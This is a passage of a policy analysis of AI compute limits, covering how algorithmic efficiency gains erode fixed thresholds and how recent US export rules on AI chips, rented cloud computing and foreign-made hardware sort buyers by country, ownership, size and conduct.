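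Later evidence partly supports each side. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 among the models it studied, while efficiency improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of 7.5. But it also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. At that extreme, one developer could use less than 10^25 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that took another developer 6 × 10^26.

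The case for using compute thresholds as a filter does not justify a ban on large training runs. Heim and Koessler themselves argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. A false alarm wastes some staff time under a reporting duty, but under a ban it prevents the model from being built at all. A ban therefore needs a different argument, which is that rival states can check compute but would never agree on tests of capability. That argument is plausible, but it means accepting considerable inaccuracy in exchange for a measure both sides can verify.

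### How fast a limit loses its force

Algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute needed for a given capability, is the main threat to any fixed limit. A short calculation shows how long one might last. Suppose a dangerous capability needs *R* operations today, an unmonitored cluster can perform *C* operations a year, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* a year. After *t* years the capability needs only *R*/*g*^*t*, so one year on the cluster is enough after

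*t* = ln(*R*/*C*) / ln(*g*)

Sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers, can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year at 40% utilisation. If *R* is 10^26, the cluster is initially 500 times too small to perform that many operations in a year. The last column of the table shows what happens if the rule limits the number of chips instead of their total speed, which allows the owner to replace the sixteen chips with faster ones.

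| Efficiency gain per year (*g*) | Years until 16 H100s suffice | Years if the owner keeps upgrading the 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Tightening the cluster limit adds little time. Cutting it from sixteen H100s to four adds 1.3 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, or about seven months if it improves 10× a year, and greatly increases the number of machines that inspectors must find. Slowing efficiency gains from 10× to 3× a year adds three years.

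### Why estimates run from 3× to 60×

So the value of *g* matters a great deal, but nobody knows it well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts it between 3× and 60× a year. The low end comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly 3× to 4× a year, including one by Amodei.

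The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more capable AI. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run. For each of several capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the compute needed fell. The median across levels is 16× a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of which levels matter most gives 60×. The author forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

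The two ends therefore describe different periods and different parts of training, and the 60× depends on a choice of weights. There is also little data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that a trend may rest on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that comparison implies a 5^12-fold improvement, or more than 200 million times. The post's own estimate is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

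Researchers disagree more deeply about what the figures measure. Part of the gain probably comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger one. Distillation does help a developer catch up using less compute, but it requires a stronger model to learn from, so it would not help anyone pass a limit that had prevented such a model from being built.

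Another part may come from methods that help most at large scale. Experiments described in the Epoch AI post compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that when this trend is extended to modern training runs, only about 2.6-fold of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 did not depend on scale. That result extrapolates far beyond the small experiments.

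If that is even roughly right, the decay formula overstates how much small clusters gain, because a gain measured at 10^25 FLOP would be much smaller on sixteen chips.

The short times in the table apply best to copying a capability that already exists. For a capability that nobody has yet reached, 3× looks like a safer planning figure than 60×, though the evidence for either is weak.

A limit on compute might also slow research into better training methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements in training methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. A cap of eight H100s per researcher or developer would still have allowed about half of the improvements. A quarter needed almost no training compute, because they were faster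 ways of doing the same arithmetic. The study leaves out failed attempts, so the research used more compute than it estimates, but researchers with fewer chips would also have found ways to use less. The compute used in such experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap may block more of them in future.

Limits can also weaken because extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) modelled a leading developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year and a small one with a constant budget of $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and methods. With their figures, the leader's advantage in prediction error peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks. A cap would then be easier to accept, because the leader would give up less, but it would also offer less protection. The result assumes that models learn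 from a fixed body of human text. The paper's comparison of models by size was inconclusive, and Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves.

### Capability from outside the main training run

A model can also improve without a larger training run through inference scaling, which means spending more compute on each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP for a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 for one that works longer on each answer. The survey found that the European threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's voluntary approach all did not count compute used for inference.

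A limit on clusters partly closes this gap. Barnett's *The Closing Window* points out that if dangerous results require a lot of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. This is one reason to limit hardware as well as training runs.

Further training after the main run causes a similar problem. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. That advice is outdated because developers now use increasing amounts of compute to teach models to reason by trial and error. The EU includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the total, which is harder to administer but leaves a smaller loophole.

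Distributed training spreads one run over several sites, so each cluster may stay below a limit that the whole run exceeds. Leading companies and smaller groups publish research on doing this over slower connections. Identity checks have the same weakness. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that proposals to make data centres verify their customers applied only above a compute threshold, so a customer could avoid the checks by dividing its work between providers. Regulators could add up a customer's use across providers, lower the permitted cluster size, or cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, an option Barnett mentions, but each of these would make the rules more intrusive.

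### Which way should the limit move?

A fixed reporting threshold catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A regulator with a small staff might therefore want to raise the threshold, and one proposal cited by Ansari would raise the EU's to 10^26. The Commission can change the threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

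Yet the same efficiency gains make each operation more useful, which is a reason to lower a limit meant to prevent a particular capability. If efficiency grows 3× a year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 after three years to keep preventing that capability. At 10× a year, it would have to fall to 10^23, which sixteen H100s can perform in six months. A reporting threshold and a cap on capability may therefore need to move in opposite directions, so one number may not suit both.

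Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold tied to the largest existing model, perhaps a tenth of its compute. Either approach could keep a reporting system manageable but would not slow development, because the limit would rise whenever the leading developers trained a larger model.

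Even a frozen limit could help a government concerned about the pace of AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 5× a year. If efficiency also grows 3× a year, "effective compute", the product of the two, grows 15× a year. Freezing the size of training runs would leave only the 3× growth from efficiency. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would continue at about 41% of its former pace (ln 3 / ln 15). With efficiency gains of 10× a year, it would continue at 59%. Progress would be slower than this if many of the efficiency gains depend on scale, and faster if developers moved the spare chips to experiments and inference.

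States will need to correct any schedule for lowering a limit as evidence comes in. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could reach on each of six tests with a given amount of training compute. Repeating the estimate shows when that score has risen, and it needs only about 20% of the full testing budget. States could agree in advance to lower a limit by a set amount each year and use such tests to adjust the rate, without renegotiating the whole limit every time a better training method appeared.

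## Deciding who is allowed to scale up

A government that limits compute also has to decide who may exceed the limit. The United States has made three different rules about this in less than two years. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, sorted buyers mainly by country and went further than any other American rule in allocating AI chips. A rule of January 2026 let companies in China apply for chips such as Nvidia's H200 if the seller and buyer met a list of conditions. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts how much computing power Chinese-owned companies may rent abroad.

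### The AI Diffusion Rule and its national quotas

BIS published the rule in the last week of the Biden administration. Companies based in the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence. Officials would by default refuse exports to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list that includes China. Most of the world fell into a middle group, including India, Israel, Brazil, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

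Each middle country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. In a single cluster at 40% utilisation, that many chips could complete a training run of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A country that pooled its whole quota could therefore have trained a model within range of the largest models of early 2025, though the biggest American companies were each buying several times as many chips in a year. A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with Washington. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it set no quotas for later years because security needs and the industry were still changing.

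Buyers in the middle group could get chips in several ways, most of which did not count against the national quota. The rule's term for an approved operator was "validated end user".

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | Any company not based in the embargoed group | 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) |
| Ordinary licence | Any company not based in the embargoed group | Counted against the host country's quota |
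| National approved operator | Any company not based in the embargoed group | About 320,000 H100s per company in each country by the end of 2027 |
| Universal approved operator | Companies based in the United States or the 18 partners | At most 25% of the company's AI compute outside the partner group and 7% in any one middle country; American companies had to keep at least half at home |

A single national approved operator could have installed more than six times the quota of the country it was in. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a company, "ABC", that buys chips under an ordinary licence. Its chips count against the host country's quota until it wins approval, when it gets its own allocation. A government that wanted more AI capacity therefore had a good reason to push its data-centre companies to seek approval, and to be choosy about hosting foreign ones that lacked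 it.

To win approval, an operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. It also had to meet other requirements on cybersecurity, supply chains, staff and ownership. The company that owned the chips applied, even if other companies ran or guarded the building, and officials could ask those companies for written assurances. Operators had a year to meet some of the requirements.

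For a large American cloud firm, the percentages mattered more than the quota. A firm with AI hardware equal to a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 outside the partner group, with no more than 70,000 in any one middle country. Because 70,000 is higher than the national quota, one American company could have installed more chips in Malaysia than all the buyers there who relied on ordinary licences. A firm that wanted to build more abroad would also have had to build more at home.

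The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Without such a control, a company that could not ship chips to a country could have shipped the finished model instead. BIS exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open one.

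Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American companies and restrict technology already in ordinary computers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the security standards but asked the Trump administration to drop the quantity limits, warning that middle-group countries would turn to China for AI. His warning was weaker in the short run, because Chinese chipmakers could not yet meet demand at home. The European Commission complained that the rule cut off some of its member states and not others, which is harder to answer. Poland is a NATO member that hosts American troops. By giving it a quota, Washington signaled that it trusted Poland less than Spain, but did not say what Poland could do to move up.

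On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November 2026 rule, describes a period when nobody was sure which parts still applied, because some restated older guidance. That rule formally removed most of the earlier one, including the control on weights.

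### The H200 rule and its conditions

The January 2026 rule concerns China directly. It offers case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The limits closely fit those two chips' published specifications. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the limit |
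|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

AMD's chip is just under the TPP limit of 21,000, and officials probably chose that number to let it through. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100, but its memory is over 40% faster, which makes it better at running large models.

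The 50% cap on shipments to China and Macau applies to each product separately, and is measured against the total TPP sold in the United States since the chip first went on sale there. Every unit of a chip has the same TPP, so at most one can be shipped to China or Macau for every two sold in the United States. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero. The Bureau of Industry and Security also limited the easier standard to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip to fit just under the threshold, as it did before.

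The cap is still high compared with the quotas of a year earlier. If Nvidia had sold a hypothetical 600,000 H200s in the United States, it could have applied to send 300,000 to China, about six times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed India under its basic quota over three years.

The promise not to delay American orders covers all of the exporter's advanced chips and the factory capacity needed to make chips for American users. In principle, an American start-up waiting for a few hundred chips comes before a Chinese company that wants a hundred thousand. But the exporter judges for itself whether a sale would delay American orders, and may allow for "normal lead times", so a start-up still waiting for its chips might have trouble showing that a Chinese sale was the reason.

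The laboratory that tests each shipment must have no financial stake in the deal, and it picks the sample itself. Its tests can catch a seller who ships chips that are faster than the licence allows, but they can't show what the buyer will do with them, so for that the rule relies on promises. The buyer must describe its customer screening and physical security. If the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will give prohibited military users remote access or, without permission from BIS, pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. This last condition partly replaces the abandoned control on weights, but it covers Chinese-trained models and depends on a seller in California checking the conduct of a data centre in China.

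The rule came with a 25% tariff, which a presidential proclamation of January 14, 2026 placed on a narrow class of imported chips that includes the H200. Chips that stay in the country for uses such as American data centres are exempt. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and could be shipped straight to China, but the easier licensing standard covers only exports from the United States, after testing there. Chips sold under that standard therefore have to enter the country first and incur the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which was an objection to the 2025 plan to take 15% of Nvidia's China revenue, and a tax on imports avoids that objection. Because the tariff makes permission more expensive, it favours the Chinese buyers with the most money rather than those with the safest plans for the chips.

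American export rules are stricter for Chinese companies' sites abroad than for their sites in China. Officials judge a request from Alibaba for H200s in Hangzhou on its merits, but they start from a presumption of refusal if it wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, because the old standard still applies to Chinese-owned companies outside China. This seems the wrong way round for a government worried about how the chips are used, since American officials have more chance of inspecting a site in Malaysia, or of persuading the Malaysian government to shut it down, than they have in China. The rule makes more sense as a way to sell chips openly to known Chinese buyers, with a tax and a cap, while discouraging purchases through third countries, where sellers can more easily lose track of the chips.

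A company that meets all the conditions gets a case-by-case review, not a guaranteed licence, and BIS published no standard for how much screening is enough. A Chinese data-centre company that improves its screening may improve its chances, but it can't calculate by how much, and it has to give an American agency the names of its Chinese customers. The rule therefore gives a well-run company some reason to change its behaviour, but less than a published promise of a licence would.

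### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

For 17 years, BIS treated cloud rental as outside the American export rules. It took that view in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. When a customer in Shanghai sends work to a server in Singapore, the customer receives the results and the server stays in Singapore. The new rule narrows BIS's position without reversing it. The rule works through the hardware licence, so a data centre that rents too much computing power to the wrong customers has trouble getting or keeping chips.

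Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Johnson counts more than 20 of these embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea, but only China has companies that rent on this scale. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is very likely, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking how the chips will be used. The requirement can also apply after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a large Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

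A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives about 758 H100s, or about 333 B200s. At 16-bit precision, the hardware's speed is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

At 40% utilisation, it performs 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10^24 in 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 386 days, and one of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Training at 8 bits, which is harder to do well, could halve these times.

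This threshold is low compared with the largest models of 2026, but it still allows serious work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours on H800 chips, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same work would take 758 H100s about five months. The allowance would also supply 94 researchers with eight H100s each, enough for about half of the training improvements in Barnett's study. A Chinese company that stays under the threshold can therefore train a model that was impressive two years ago, or test many ideas for a model it plans to train at home.

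A developer could try to get round the threshold by renting from several data centres. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. If it joined them for one training run and lost no efficiency, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks. But joining them might make them linked data centres, and each provider would have to find out what its customer was doing elsewhere. Running a finished model is easier to divide, because ten sites can answer different users without exchanging anything. The threshold therefore obstructs large training runs more than it obstructs a big Chinese chatbot service abroad.

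The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products a shopper sees or which video plays next. Chinese shopping and social media companies use many chips for this abroad, and BIS judged that it did not pose the same threat. The exemption depends on the purpose of the computing, which is much harder to check than its quantity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs chips both to recommend videos and to develop some of China's leading AI models. A data centre that rents to such a company would need a way to tell these uses apart, and the customer would have an incentive to describe doubtful cases as recommendation.

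Data centres that already rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to companies that plan to expand, since they will want newer chips, but a weaker one to owners who expect to recover the cost of their current chips and then leave the business. Morrison Foerster also note that BIS made contestable claims about whether some past rentals were legal, which may worry operators more than the deadline.

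Oddly, a Chinese company that wants to own 2,000 H100s in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian data centre that wants to rent it the same chips gets a case-by-case review. One possible reason is that the data centre can cut off a customer. If BIS approved rentals only with logs of the customer's work and a power to end the contract, renting could give the United States more control than a ban, which would leave the company looking for smuggled chips.

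### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, though Morrison Foerster says whoever ships or transfers the chips must file them. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make chips for foreign designers and includes a warning of penalties for states that tolerate evasion.

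The American exemption immediately affects competition. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian company plan identical data centres next to each other in Johor, with the same guards and local customers. Microsoft's supplier has to report its shipments, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. The Malaysian company can't become exempt by improving its security, because the exemption depends on where a company's parent has its headquarters. There is a security argument for this, since American prosecutors can reach Microsoft's records and executives more easily. But the AI Diffusion Rule would have offered the Malaysian company approved status if it met a standard, and the new exemption offers it nothing comparable.

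The five-country requirement is also hard on small buyers. The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to remote access, but much smaller exports to the five countries need a licence. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a start-up in São Paulo could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Now it may have to apply for one to buy a handful of servers, or rent from an American cloud firm that can bring in chips more easily. A start-up would often rent anyway. A national AI project has more to lose, because governments often start such projects to avoid depending on foreign cloud firms.

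Companies reacted within weeks. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. They also describe banks pausing loans and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the rule. Much of this reaction is caution about an unclear rule, and some of the business may resume once BIS starts granting licences. But it shows that operators change their plans when their future supply of chips is at stake.

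One large gap remains in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. No chip leaves the country, so there is no export to license. This defeats much of the purpose of the controls if they are meant to deny Chinese companies computing power. An American site would, however, suit a policy of giving them access on conditions, since the government could inspect the building and order its operator to disconnect a customer. Congress or BIS would still have to write those conditions.

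### Sorting by country, ownership, size or conduct

The three rules affect the same actors very differently.

| Actor | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American cloud firms | Could expand abroad with approval, within percentages | Their chip orders come before China's | Exempt from the five-country licence, subject to reporting; need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from abroad |
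| National AI projects outside the partner group | Had a quota, with more for approved operators or by agreement | No direct effect | Need a licence in the five countries |
| Start-ups | Could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence | American ones have priority over Chinese buyers | Can rent freely unless Chinese-owned; need a licence to import chips in the five countries |
| Chinese firms | Presumed refusal for chips | Can apply for H200-class chips in China; presumed refusal elsewhere | Can rent about 758 H100s from an overseas data centre; above that, the provider needs a licence |

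Sorting by country is the simplest method, since an official needs only an address. It also treats every company in a country alike, so a careful Indian operator would have begun with the same standing as a careless one. A company can do little about its country's status, but a government can do more by changing its laws or signing an agreement. Country groups are therefore useful when Washington wants something that only a government can deliver, such as customs inspections. They work only if the government knows what would improve its status. The AI Diffusion Rule partly met this condition by offering to double quotas. The November rule names five risky countries, and its published summary includes no criteria for leaving the list.

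Ownership is a better guide than location to who will benefit from the chips. If officials looked only at addresses, a Chinese developer could open a subsidiary in Singapore and buy whatever a Singaporean company could. The ultimate-parent test prevents this, but applying it takes a lot of investigation. Two reporters who cover the subject disagree about Megaspeed, a company under American investigation over Nvidia chips that may have reached China. Stan calls it a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it a Chinese one. The November rule makes data centres and exporters investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control", but a small cloud firm will rarely have better information than these reporters. A Chinese-owned company also cannot earn better treatment through its conduct alone, because it can leave the category only by changing its owners and headquarters or appearing to change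 them.

Size thresholds spare small users and let officials concentrate on buyers who could train large models. They are the easiest test to combine with the others, and all three American designs include one. Their weakness is that customers can divide their purchases to stay below the threshold. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster already advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest. Separating them could be honest compliance, since it makes the Chinese share easier to measure, or a first step towards splitting one large customer into several small ones. Officials can tell which it is only by comparing different providers' records.

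A conduct test is the only one of the four that rewards a company for acting better, but it costs the most to run, because someone has to write the standard, check that companies meet it and withdraw permission from those that don't. It also favours large firms. Amazon can spread the cost of FedRAMP High over millions of chips, while a start-up with 500 cannot, so a conduct test needs a size exemption as well. BIS combined the two in the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted small orders and let large operators earn approval. That part of the rule was worth keeping. The national quotas caused most of the resentment, and approved operators could have exceeded them anyway.

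Yet even the conditions these rules place on companies' conduct concern the security of chips and weights, not how a developer trains or tests its models. A company could pass every check and then train a model with dangerous abilities and no safeguards. And since American developers need no permission to train at home, the companies already furthest ahead may scale up as fast as they can buy chips and electricity, while their competitors are limited by quotas, have to apply for permission, or are refused.

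To slow development generally, a government would also have to require its own companies to get authorisation for large training runs, and base that authorisation partly on their safety work. It could build on these rules, because a data centre operator that must identify a customer renting more than 758 H100s, and that customer's ultimate owner, already collects some of the information a licence would need. The November rule requires this only for customers from embargoed countries. Extending it to American developers would be technically simple but politically much harder, because the US government would be asking its own companies to wait for permission.

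## Where enforcement power lies in the supply chain and the law

A data-centre operator in Malaysia has little reason to fear an American fine, but more reason to fear that nobody will sell it the next generation of chips. American licensing works abroad because a few companies supply the whole world and American law gives them strong reasons to refuse a sale. But the companies best placed to refuse often know little about who will use the chips.

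### One chip from the machine to the customer

AI chips are made with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. ASML sells them to a handful of chipmakers and its engineers maintain them on site, so it knows where they are, but it can't know whose chips they will be printing in five years. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the US government also has leverage because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source.

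TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the kind that calculate rather than store data. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its high-bandwidth memory side by side so that data can move between them quickly. No competitor packages chips at a similar scale with as few defects. Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. If one of them refused to supply a customer, the customer could try the other two, so all three would have to refuse to cut off the supply.

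Nvidia and AMD design chips in the United States and pay TSMC to make them. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the chips into servers. A data-centre owner installs the servers and may rent them to a cloud company, which rents them out again. Many firms compete at these last stages, but ownership is still concentrated by country. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models.

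The speeds in this table are rough.

| Stage | Who can refuse | Most direct jurisdiction | What the supplier sees | When a refusal bites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, with the whole market | Netherlands | The factory | Years; sooner if repairs stop too |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, with almost all advanced logic | Taiwan | The designer | Months |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with the whole market between them | South Korea, United States | The chip designer or packager | Months, once stocks run out |
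| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and a few others | Mostly United States | Server makers and large customers | Weeks to months |
| Server assembly | Many manufacturers | Taiwan and wherever the factory is | The named buyer and delivery address | Weeks |
| Data centre | Many owners | Host country | The tenant | Days |
| Cloud service | Many providers | Host country and provider's home country | The account holder and how much it uses | Minutes |

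ASML and TSMC could stop production for everyone, but they are far from the final user. A cloud company can see who is using its chips and cut off a single account, but the customer can go to a competitor. Much of American export law since 2023 is meant to address this problem by requiring firms that can withhold supply to find out more about their customers.

A refusal to sell new chips also leaves the old ones running. Suppose a developer's computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year. Six months after its supply stops, it has 63% of what it would have had. After one year it has 40%, and after two years 16%. Supply can also take months to stop. When the United States tightened its rules in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, but kept delivering existing ones until September.

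Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, in the worst case, governments could halt the production of new AI chips, because so few factories and suppliers exist and nobody could build an advanced chip factory in secret. They assess only whether a halt is technically feasible. It would also require the governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to sacrifice some of their most valuable industries, and no government has come close to proposing that.

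### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Export law ordinarily covers goods that leave a country, but the foreign direct product rule also lets the United States control some goods that were never on its territory. A foreign-made chip can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if a major piece of equipment in the factory that made it is such a product. The chip, its destination or its buyer must also be one that the rule covers. Every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so in practice most cases depend on what the chip is, where it is going or who is buying it.

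The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would struggle to keep its factories running without American parts, software and service, and its largest customers are American companies. It therefore has good reason to comply with American controls, even though the United States cannot send inspectors into its factories in Taiwan without permission, and even where an American court could not easily enforce a judgment.

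In December 2024, BIS widened the rule's reach with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which added controls on HBM. These cover Korean memory as well as American because Korean factories also use American tools. Companies had until December 31, four weeks after the rule took effect, to comply. The rule also covers some foreign chipmaking machines simply because they contain a chip that nobody could have made without American technology, and modern machines contain many such chips. BIS confirmed that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or renews its licence, needs the same permission as the program itself. A chip designer may therefore lose access to American design software it already has when the licence expires.

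The older and simpler de minimis rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. It usually applies when controlled American content exceeds 25% of the product's value, or 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. A $10 million machine would normally be covered if it contained $3 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $2 million. The foreign direct product rule can still cover the machine with $2 million of American parts, because that rule depends on how a product was made. Morrison Foerster explain that, under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a seller who knows about a prohibited data-centre use cannot rely on the de minimis rule, even if the American item is a small part of a foreign-made system.

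### Naming companies and tracing their owners

The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. For some of them, BIS adds a footnote that extends the foreign direct product rule. In October 2023 it listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, a total of 13 entities. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that this required foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, to get a licence before sending chips to any of these entities. A December 2024 footnote places similar restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

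A list of names is easy to understand but also easy to get around, because a listed company can set up a new company that isn't on the list. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have covered many subsidiaries without naming them. Six weeks later, it suspended this broader rule. The suspension ends on November 9, 2026 unless it is extended (BIS, 2025).

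Even the basic list has depended on politics. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had made no additions to it since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, while seeking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More investigators would help catch listed companies, but they can't make up for a decision not to list new ones.

Since November 2023, BIS has used an ultimate-parent test to require licences for advanced AI chips. The test covers a Chinese company's new subsidiary from the day it opens, without BIS having to list it, as long as the seller traces the subsidiary's ownership correctly.

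For a year, exporters were unsure whether this test still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce that system, but did not make clear whether the older requirement inside it still applied. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), some Chinese companies set up subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, which bought advanced chips on the assumption that they needed no licence. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington on May 29, 2026, and BIS responded on Sunday, May 31.

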